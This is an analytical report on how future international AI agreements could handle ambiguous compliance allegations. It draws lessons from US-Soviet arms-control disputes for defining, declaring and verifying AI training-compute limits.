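# Handling ambiguous compliance allegations in future international AI agreements

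## What an ambiguous compliance allegation is, and where AI agreements stand

A compliance allegation is a claim by one state that another has broken an agreement between them to limit weapons or some other dangerous activity. It is ambiguous when the available facts, the wording of the rule, or both leave the matter open. The United States made such an allegation against the Soviet Union in January 1984. Under SALT II, the two countries' 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, each side could test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already named its SS-24. It then flight-tested a second missile, the SS-25, which Soviet officials described as a modernised SS-13, a design from the 1960s. The treaty counted a missile as new if it differed from its predecessor by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly,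 the payload it can carry). American analysts estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight differed from the SS-13's by more than that. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had the old missile's figures wrong. In its first report on the matter, the Reagan administration called the evidence somewhat ambiguous and the missile a probable violation. It dropped the word "probable" in the next year's report. The two governments never agreed, and in 1986 the United States stopped observing the treaty.

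Monitoring is the collection of information about a party's conduct, and verification is the judgement, based on that information, of whether the party complies. In the SS-25 case, American radars and antennas monitored the test flights, and officials did the verification when they compared two throw-weights and called the difference a breach. The radars and antennas were national technical means, the systems a state uses to collect information remotely without the other side's help, which also include photographic satellites. Under SALT II, the forum for such complaints was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries had set up in 1972. It was a consultative body, a standing commission of the parties that discusses compliance questions but cannot impose a ruling.

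### Four sources of ambiguity

Doubt can enter at four points, and a single dispute may involve several of them.

An allegation can be ambiguous because it is unclear what happened. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and for more than a decade outsiders could not establish whether the outbreak came from tainted meat, as the Soviet government claimed, or from a military laboratory.

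A rule's meaning may be unclear even when everyone accepts the facts. In 1985 the Reagan administration interpreted the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement on missile defences, as allowing tests of space-based defences built on new technologies such as lasers. The Soviet government rejected that interpretation, as did several of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty.

A measurement may be too imprecise to show whether a party exceeded a limit. American seismologists' estimates of the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests had errors large enough that a lawful test just under the limit could look like a violation.

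Finally, it may be unclear whether a breach was deliberate. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Underground tests sometimes leaked debris across borders, which violated the treaty's text but may well have been accidental.

An agreement on AI would face all four kinds of ambiguity. A satellite can show that a data centre is drawing full power, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Parties can disagree about whether a rule on "training" covers the computation a developer uses to generate training data. Two honest estimates of the size of the same training run can fall on opposite sides of a limit. An automated job can also exceed the limit because an engineer configured it badly. These ambiguities call for different remedies. Inspectors can often find out what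 goes on inside a building, but they will seldom find proof of intent. They cannot resolve a dispute over what a word means, so the parties have to agree on a definition.

### The treaties

Eight agreements supply most of the historical cases. Seven were bargains between Washington and Moscow.

| Agreement | Dates | What it limited | Consultative body | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Signed and in force 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | Standing Consultative Commission | Expired 1977; both sides said they would go on observing it |
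| ABM Treaty | Signed and in force 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites per country, later one | Standing Consultative Commission | US withdrew 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Bans developing, making and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | No standing commission; parties consult one another and may complain to the UN Security Council | Still in force |
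| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1974, in force 1990 | Underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT) | None at first; Bilateral Consultative Commission under the 1990 protocol | Still in force |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never in force | Long-range missiles and bombers, and new types of missile | Standing Consultative Commission | US stopped observing it in 1986 |
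| INF Treaty | Signed 1987, in force 1988 | Bans ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Special Verification Commission | US withdrew 2019 |
| START | Signed 1991, in force 1994 | 6,000 warheads per side, by the treaty's own counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Expired 2009 |
| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads per side | Bilateral Consultative Commission | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired February 2026 |

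AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) noted that New START was the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia. China, whose participation any serious AI agreement would need, joined only the Biological Weapons Convention, in 1984. It has stayed out of nuclear reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. AP puts that arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China, one of the two leading AI powers, therefore has little practice in the kind of bilateral dispute in the table, and it has a settled argument against accepting limits while it is behind.

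### What an AI agreement would limit

To train an AI model, a developer uses chips to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Almost all of this work is addition and multiplication, and each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training limit caps the total computation, usually measured in FLOP, that a developer may use to train one model. A small group of chips can reach the same total as a large group if it runs for long enough.

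A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as the unit for such comparisons, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a thousand H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations.

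Under an evaluation commitment, a government, or the companies it answers for, promises to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and to act on the result. For instance, testers might check whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If it can, the model might be withheld until its developer has dealt with the problem. To assess compliance, another state would have to judge whether the tests were thorough enough, whether the testers reported them fairly and whether the response was adequate, rather than add up a total. Reasonable people disagree about all three, even within one company.

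### What exists between governments

As of early December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding limit on AI training. The closest arrangement between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, which they announced in late September at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Earlier that month, American and Chinese officials held a first conversation on AI during trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

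The U.S. and Chinese announcements match on substance but use different terms for the subject. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty would need one term with one definition.

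The more important gap is in the incident channel. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, which narrows the term somewhat but leaves each government to decide what threatens it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it is also unclear what notice the two sides would give each other. At the same summit, they promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the AI channel is part of a wider effort to keep accidents from growing into confrontations.

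Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said after the summit that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, Stan reported. Trump had voiced reluctance to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded somewhat more ambitious. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest that either government has come in these talks to discussing evaluation commitments, but sharing testing methods does not commit a state to using them.

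Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he described the pledge in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone picking a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

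Under the published terms, each country can check very little of the other's conduct. The dialogue had a date, and each side knows whether the other attended. No published term requires either government to use the channel to report a defined event within a set time, so a government that kept quiet after an accident would break no rule that the other could cite. The military pledge does describe conduct, but satellites cannot show whether an officer weighed a recommendation or merely pressed a key, and the reports mention no declarations, inspections or records that would. If one country accused the other of breaking the pledge, they could dispute both the facts and the meaning of the rule, and there is no consultative body to hear the accusation.

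The summit also left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin remarked that nobody would have to comply with it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

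### Two proposals

Anyone studying disputes over real AI limits therefore has to work from proposals. One of the two fullest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, but people could keep using existing AI. The agreement would restrict three things.

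The first is the scale of training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These ceilings are low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would prohibit training either of them again. They chose low figures because no one knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with a given amount of computation. For the same reason, the parties could change the thresholds later. That seems sensible, though it gives them something else to dispute, since a run that began under one ceiling might finish under another.

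No one could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s would take roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes a hidden run above the ban impractical on one such cluster. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. The cap therefore protects the ban much better than the approval rule beneath it, and a party might suspect a small unapproved run but never be able to prove it.

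The draft also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine the verification methods, to be checked partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Ambiguity about meaning would be worst here, because two competent scientists could read the same paper on training methods and disagree about whether it advances toward superintelligence. A total in FLOP, by contrast, is easy to state, though hard to measure.

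Scher and colleagues would find and monitor the chips by combining intelligence gathering with supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, on-site inspectors and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place that one party suspects. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the draft also has articles on disputes. Its proponents acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that the agreement would have drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI and some risk that verification leaks sensitive information.

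The other long proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecasts of AI development. Neither proposal binds any government.

### Whether arms control is a fair comparison

A serious objection to drawing on the treaties in the table is that AI is very different from a missile. A missile is a single-purpose object of measurable size, kept in a silo or submarine and owned by a government. AI is a general-purpose industry. Private companies own most of the chips, the same chips can train a forbidden model and serve hospitals and banks, and a finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The existence of a banned missile proves a violation, whereas a building full of AI chips doesn't show how they are being used. If arms control worked because its objects were easy to count, its record offers few lessons for AI.

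This description of the difference is mostly right, though it fits some of the treaties better than others. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the force of underground nuclear explosions, which the other side had to estimate from distant tremors. The Biological Weapons Convention covers work with vaccines and fermenters, where peaceful and forbidden activity can look alike, and its history of unresolved accusations tends to support the objector. Scher and colleagues respond to the point about counting by arguing that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. This makes the chips traceable, but tracing them does not show what they are computing.

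The better reply is that the comparison concerns procedure. When one state believes another has cheated but cannot prove it, someone has to decide who may complain and to whom, what response the accused owes, how much inspectors may see, and what the accuser may do in the meantime. These questions arise in any agreement between states that no court can enforce, whatever its subject. Arms control negotiators have answered them many times, sometimes badly, and the results are on record.

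Not all of the answers will carry over to AI agreements, and they are most likely to fail by being too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the SS-25 for more than two years while the missile went from testing into service. By comparison, a thousand H100 chips could finish a prohibited training run in about a month.

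## Writing limits and declarations that leave less to dispute

A prohibited training run could finish before two governments had agreed what the prohibition covered, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to settle most questions of wording before signing. American and Soviet negotiators often failed to do so. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, trace many of the early compliance concerns to vague or ambiguous treaty language. The negotiators had left a central term undefined in the case of the SS-19 missile. They had also agreed on a rule about missile test data that the United States could not apply without revealing which data its intelligence services needed.

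### The SS-19 and the undefined "heavy" missile

The SALT I Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The United States wanted to limit the largest Soviet missiles because they could carry enough explosive power to threaten American missile silos. But the two delegations never agreed on what size made a missile heavy. On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the American delegation made a unilateral statement that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree, according to a State Department report printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

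The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres. Its replacement, the SS-19, had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, according to a critical account, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). That made it plainly heavy by the American definition, but the only size limit both sides had accepted applied to silos. Silo dimensions could not increase "significantly", which both sides took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Soviet engineers had fitted a much bigger missile into a silo of nearly the same size, and American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had exceeded that figure.

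Even the percentage was open to dispute. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, held that the 15 per cent applied to a silo's depth or its diameter, but not to both in full. The text did not settle the point, and it mattered, because a cylinder's volume grows with its depth and with the square of its diameter:

15 per cent wider: 1.15² ≈ 1.32 times the volume

15 per cent wider and deeper: 1.15³ ≈ 1.52 times the volume

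The United States raised the SS-19 with the Soviet Union in early 1975 but did not call it a violation. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission at the time, later told senators that unilateral statements bind nobody. But in some explanations to Congress, officials had suggested that the United States' own unilateral statement would control the problem. Graybeal recalled a questioner on Capitol Hill suggesting that the missile violated the agreement as Congress had understood it. The United States therefore had no claim against the Soviet Union based on the statement, though critics at home could still cite it as grounds for complaint.

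The definition was still on a list of unresolved issues attached to a SALT II draft of November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The negotiators settled it in 1979, in the treaty reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A missile was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile in service at signature, which the parties named as the SS-19. They also limited the growth of a silo to 32 per cent of its volume, the increase that results from widening its diameter alone by 15 per cent. These were good definitions, but they came seven years late, and the United States got them by accepting as light the missile it had objected to.

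### Test data and the word "impedes"

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. The other side can intercept this telemetry and use it to estimate the missile's weight and how much it can carry. If the testing side encrypts the data, the other side learns much less.

SALT I barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Critics argued that the Soviet Union broke this rule when it encoded telemetry from tests of the SS-20, a medium-range missile. The State Department replied in 1979 that encoding would be a breach only if it impeded verification of the agreement, and that it had not. The SALT II negotiators made this reasoning an explicit rule, allowing each party to encode telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of compliance with the treaty.

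Applying that rule required knowing which measurements the other side needed. Only the United States could say what it needed, but answering would have shown Soviet engineers which channels American antennas were receiving and which ones to hide. Graybeal saw the danger but still preferred the general wording. He argued that an exact list would expose intelligence sources, and that the United States could challenge Soviet conduct more easily without one.

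He was half right, since the Reagan administration did bring the challenge in January 1984. Its report to Congress, published by the Reagan Library (1984), found that Soviet encryption on new missiles deliberately impeded verification, and the administration reaffirmed the finding in February 1985. But the loose wording helped the Soviet Union as much as the United States. Soviet officials could reply that the encrypted channels carried nothing relevant to the treaty, and the Americans could hardly rebut this without describing what data they were missing. Encryption also made the SS-25 dispute harder to settle, because one American charge about that missile rested on the only test for which data were available.

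In START, the negotiators removed the judgement from the rule. Each side had to broadcast its test data unencrypted, with narrow exceptions, and hand over recordings afterwards. Neither had to prove it needed a particular measurement. An AI agreement would face the same choice over computing records, because data centres encrypt their customers' work for ordinary commercial reasons. A ban on encryption that "impedes verification" would invite a repeat of the telemetry dispute. A fixed list of records that every data centre must keep readable would leave much less to dispute.

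### What data exchanges settled

A data exchange consists of the declarations and notifications that parties owe one another under an agreement. The SALT II data base was an early and modest example. The two governments agreed that on 1 November 1978 the United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,398, and they gave figures for nine other categories. They were to report changes at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year. Regular reporting mattered because the figures changed quickly. By the day of signature in June 1979, the Soviet count of launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had risen from 576 to 608. Without an update, an analyst using the older list might have mistaken 32 lawful launchers for undeclared ones.

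The data base contained totals but no locations or missile weights. The missing weights contributed to the SS-25 dispute because the parties had a precise 5 per cent rule but no agreed throw-weight for the older missile to apply it to.

Later treaties filled these gaps. The INF memorandum of 1987 gave the number and location of missiles and launchers, site by site, along with their dimensions and photographs. The parties updated it every six months and notified each other of movements between updates. The START memorandum added a throw-weight for each type of missile, and the parties kept it current through further notifications. The treaty's first article, in the text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, extended the parties' obligations to the memorandum.

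With only a numerical limit, an accuser's analysts had to estimate the other side's whole force and compare the total with that limit. Once sites were also declared, a single missile at an undeclared site was enough to require an explanation.

A declaration proves that a government has made a particular claim, which others can then test. Soviet officials once declared that they had dismantled several test launchers under the agreed procedures, and American intelligence found that they had not followed the procedures fully. A declaration can also show that the accuser is mistaken. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report six submarine launchers above a threshold that required it to dismantle older missiles. The Soviet Union reported 23, and after checking, the Americans concluded that the Soviet figure was right. But a declaration cannot prove that it is complete.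 If a government hides a missile and leaves it off the list, the list looks the same as an honest one, and only outside information or an inspection can reveal the omission.

### How precise the rules should be

Graybeal thought that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential, but he also warned that the other side may design around a very specific limit. This happened after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of computer chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the rate at which they exchanged data with other chips. The exact thresholds made it easy to tell whether a sale was lawful, but they also made it easy to build a lawful chip that defeated the rule's purpose. Nvidia slowed the data exchange of its A100 chip and sold the modified version in China as the A800. American officials dropped the data-rate threshold a year later.

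Precision can also turn a harmless lapse into a violation. Under procedures agreed in 1974, the Soviet Union had four months to dismantle each launcher it replaced. In early 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 launchers. Graybeal called this a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of, though he did not believe the Soviet Union had too many working launchers at the time. A vaguer deadline might have let both sides overlook the delay. But the exact deadline left Soviet officials little to deny. They admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had finished. So a precise rule may make it harder to compromise over whether a breach occurred but easier to agree on a remedy.

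On balance, the historical record supports precise wording, at least for the terms that decide whether a party is over the limit. Detail in one part of a treaty does not make up for vagueness in another. The INF Treaty had a long memorandum, but its loose definition of a cruise missile's range still caused trouble decades later. SALT II combined exact limits with a general promise not to circumvent the treaty. An AI agreement could do the same and give the two kinds of rule different effects. Exceeding an exact limit would be a breach. A party that suspected circumvention would be entitled to an explanation and a discussion of whether the rule needed changing, but the suspected circumvention would not by itself establish a breach.

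### What a training limit must define

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but whether a run exceeds that limit can depend on which computation is counted. The European Commission (2025) has already had to decide what to count for the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its guidelines start from the general principle that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then cover particular cases. These rules are for companies whose regulator can demand information from them, and some of the exemptions would be risky in an agreement between rival states.

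**Operations and number formats.** Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or with shorter ones that take less time. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, which is crude but easy to check. A treaty would also have to cover integer (whole-number) arithmetic. If it counted only "floating-point operations", a developer that did most of its training with 8-bit integers could report a total near zero.

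Whether a training run exceeds a limit can also depend on whether repeated calculations count. The usual formula assumes six operations per parameter per token, two for running the model forward and four for working out how to adjust it. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which can add two more operations. A run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula would then require the chips to perform 1.2 × 10^24, which is above the ban's threshold. The Commission does not count the repeated calculations. It may be better for a treaty to count them, because an inspector can more easily establish how much a chip calculated than why.

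**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and another later adds 2 × 10^23. Each run is below the banned level, but the finished model has received 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total. It would be unclear whether a limit on "training runs" covers this model, but a limit on each model's cumulative total clearly would.

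The EU uses a different threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. This spares small businesses much paperwork, but it would be a poor way to decide when a treaty's count starts again. Five successive developers, each adding just under a third of the computation already used, would multiply the total about fourfold.

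**Reinforcement learning.** Here a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. Generating the attempts can take more computation than the adjustments. It costs roughly two operations per parameter per token, because the model only runs forward. Take a model with 20 billion parameters whose initial training used 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If it then writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 2 trillion of them, the additional cost is:

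attempts: 2 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

adjustments: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The model's total is 5.4 × 10^23 without the attempts, which is well below the ban, and about 1.3 × 10^24 with them. Two honest accountants could disagree about whether this run was legal unless the agreement specified which figure to use.

**Synthetic data.** Developers also use models to write training data for other models. If the data are not public, the Commission counts the computation used to generate them, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data are exempt because it may be impossible to tell them from other public data. In an agreement between states, that exemption would be a loophole. A laboratory could spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP generating data, post them online the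 day before training began, and leave the whole amount out of its declaration.

**Counting several runs as one.** Three laboratories might each train a model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP and then average the parameters to make a fourth. The Commission adds the contributions together, giving 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer might also pause a run, save the model and resume months later under a new project name. Both cases become clearer if the agreement counts the computation used to train the model and every earlier model whose parameters went into it, regardless of who did the training or where. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case. The small model gains abilities from the larger model but none of its parameters, and the Commission does not count the computation that trained the larger one. Without a rule on distillation, a treaty would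 leave open whether a party could distil a model that another country had trained with more computation than the ban allows.

**Chips.** The parties must also decide which hardware to count. Data centres contain many processors that are of little use for AI, and some chips sold for video games can train small models. The proposed cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities also requires a definition of equivalence. A new chip might match an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but reach only half its speed in 16-bit. An unmonitored site could then hold 16 of these chips if the parties compared 8-bit speed, or 32 if they compared 16-bit speed. A published list that gives each chip model a fixed rating would settle the matter for existing chips, but each new chip would need a rating too.

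Good definitions would not remove every doubt. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, and when a total is that close to a limit, better wording cannot settle whether the limit was exceeded, because the uncertainty is in the measurement.

### What the parties would declare

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that states report their chips and data centres, that inspectors confirm the reports, and that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. They would concentrate on tracking chips because secret data centres may be hard to find and many small sites could share one training run. A set of declarations along these lines might look like this:

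| Declaration | Contents | Dispute it would narrow | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Model, serial number, owner and location of each covered chip; transfers, failures and disposals | Whether chips found at a site are lawful | That no undeclared chips exist |
| Facilities | Address, power supply, number of chips, network connections | Whether a new or expanding site should have been on the list | What the chips are computing |
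| Training-run records | Dates, chips and hours used, number format, parameters, tokens, earlier models, sources of synthetic data, total FLOP | Whether two projects belong to the same model; how the developer reached its total | That the developer recorded every run |

Scher and Thiergart call the use of the registry "compute accounting". Once inspectors have confirmed what most of a data centre's chips were doing, the operator tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator would have to account for a little over 90 per cent of those chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, and 99.9 per cent to rule out an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP.

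The account also has to carry over from month to month. If the same centre left only 1 per cent of its hours unexplained each month, it would have enough for a forbidden run after ten months. Several centres could reach that total sooner by combining their unexplained hours, so the parties would need to add these up across a country.

Such records would be much more revealing than a list of missile silos. The number of parameters in a new model and the number of tokens used to train it can be valuable trade secrets, and a map of data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them. The parties might therefore exchange totals routinely and keep the detailed records sealed at the data centre until a question arose. Inspectors would then need a way to read the records without learning unrelated secrets.

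### Keeping the definitions current

Arms control negotiators often attached agreed statements to a treaty, short texts that defined a phrase or settled an awkward case. In SALT II, for example, the two sides agreed that a "significant increase" in test launchers meant 15 per cent or more, and that 177 old, partly dismantled American launchers did not count. The parties to an AI agreement could attach worked examples, such as the reinforcement-learning run above, and state the correct total for each. Developers would probably find these easier to follow than a longer definition.

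The examples would need regular revision. The parties to the ABM Treaty reviewed it every five years, which is far too slow for AI. A review every six months, with special sessions when a new training method appears, seems more realistic. Revised rules should apply only to runs that start after their adoption, so that a lawful run doesn't become a violation halfway through.

Changes would come faster if they did not need fresh ratification. The dismantling procedures of 1974 are a useful precedent. Graybeal explained that they were legally binding but added no new limits, so the administration sent them to Congress for information without seeking its consent. Counting rules for AI are harder to separate from the limit itself. Counting reinforcement-learning attempts could more than double a model's total, which would have much the same effect as halving the limit. Legislatures would probably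 want a say in changes of that size.

Negotiators should also not leave the difficult definitions for later. In SALT II they left the criteria for future heavy bombers to the Standing Consultative Commission, and Graybeal reported in 1979 that even officials within the American government were struggling to agree on them. A party that benefits from a gap has an incentive to prolong the talks. A default rule can reduce that incentive. For example, any computation used to develop a model could count in full until the parties agree otherwise. A party that wants an exemption would then have to seek it before the run begins.

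## Judging a measurement close to a numerical limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a clear limit of 150 kilotons on the yield, or explosive force, of underground nuclear tests. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it, while many American seismologists replied that the evidence was consistent with compliance. Both sides read the treaty the same way but disagreed about how to estimate a test's yield from the tremor it caused.

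Politics largely determined the treaty's limit. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalled that the delegations left the limit blank in their draft for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to fill in at their Moscow summit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviet side could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because he had learned overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. American officials thought they could monitor any of these three limits from outside the Soviet Union. The Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

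### From a tremor to a yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists measured the first waves to arrive from the explosion, called P waves, at many distant stations. They averaged the readings into a magnitude, m, and converted it into a yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log Y + c

The values of a and b came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields the Americans knew. The last term, c, corrected for geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why this correction mattered. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the rock is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there therefore registered roughly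 0.35 magnitude units higher than an identical one in Nevada.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in c produces a large error in the yield. The United States kept its value of b secret, but 0.75 will serve as an illustration. An analyst who left out the correction would then estimate a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons at:

150 × 10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons

American officials had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimated yield of 300 kilotons.

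A wrong value of c is a systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. Random errors also scattered the estimates on both sides of the true yield. US officials usually described the combined uncertainty as a "factor of two". If the Soviet Union tested at exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half of them between 118 and 190.

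### The findings of "likely" violation

After the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force's estimates for some Soviet tests were well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Soviet officials rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a geological correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction and the same illustrative value of b, a 150-kiloton test would be estimated at about 260 kilotons. Such caution may be sensible in an intelligence estimate, but it makes the estimate a poor basis for an accusation.

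The government raised the correction several times over the following decade. In March 1987, the Reagan administration still told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". That August, in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the claims of cheating on a failure to account properly for the differences between the test sites.

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues had recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves and a correction of 0.35, they estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. When they added surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, the highest estimate fell to 161 and the average to 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that even with a lower correction, only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests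 had central estimates above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. This is expected when a country often tests at the limit, because about half of the estimates for those tests will be too high.

The administration also had evidence besides the formula. About two years after the treaty was signed, the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger, which might mean that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then ignored it. But the same pattern had appeared in the two years before the treaty, and Soviet officials may simply have moved their larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan.

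On balance the scientists had the better case, though some of its advocates had an interest in the outcome. Gregory van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Christopher Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned against testing. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, reached the same conclusion from its own statistical studies, and its agreement therefore counts for more. All this work showed that the estimates looked as they would if the Soviet Union was observing the limit, but it could not show that every Soviet test was below 150 kilotons.

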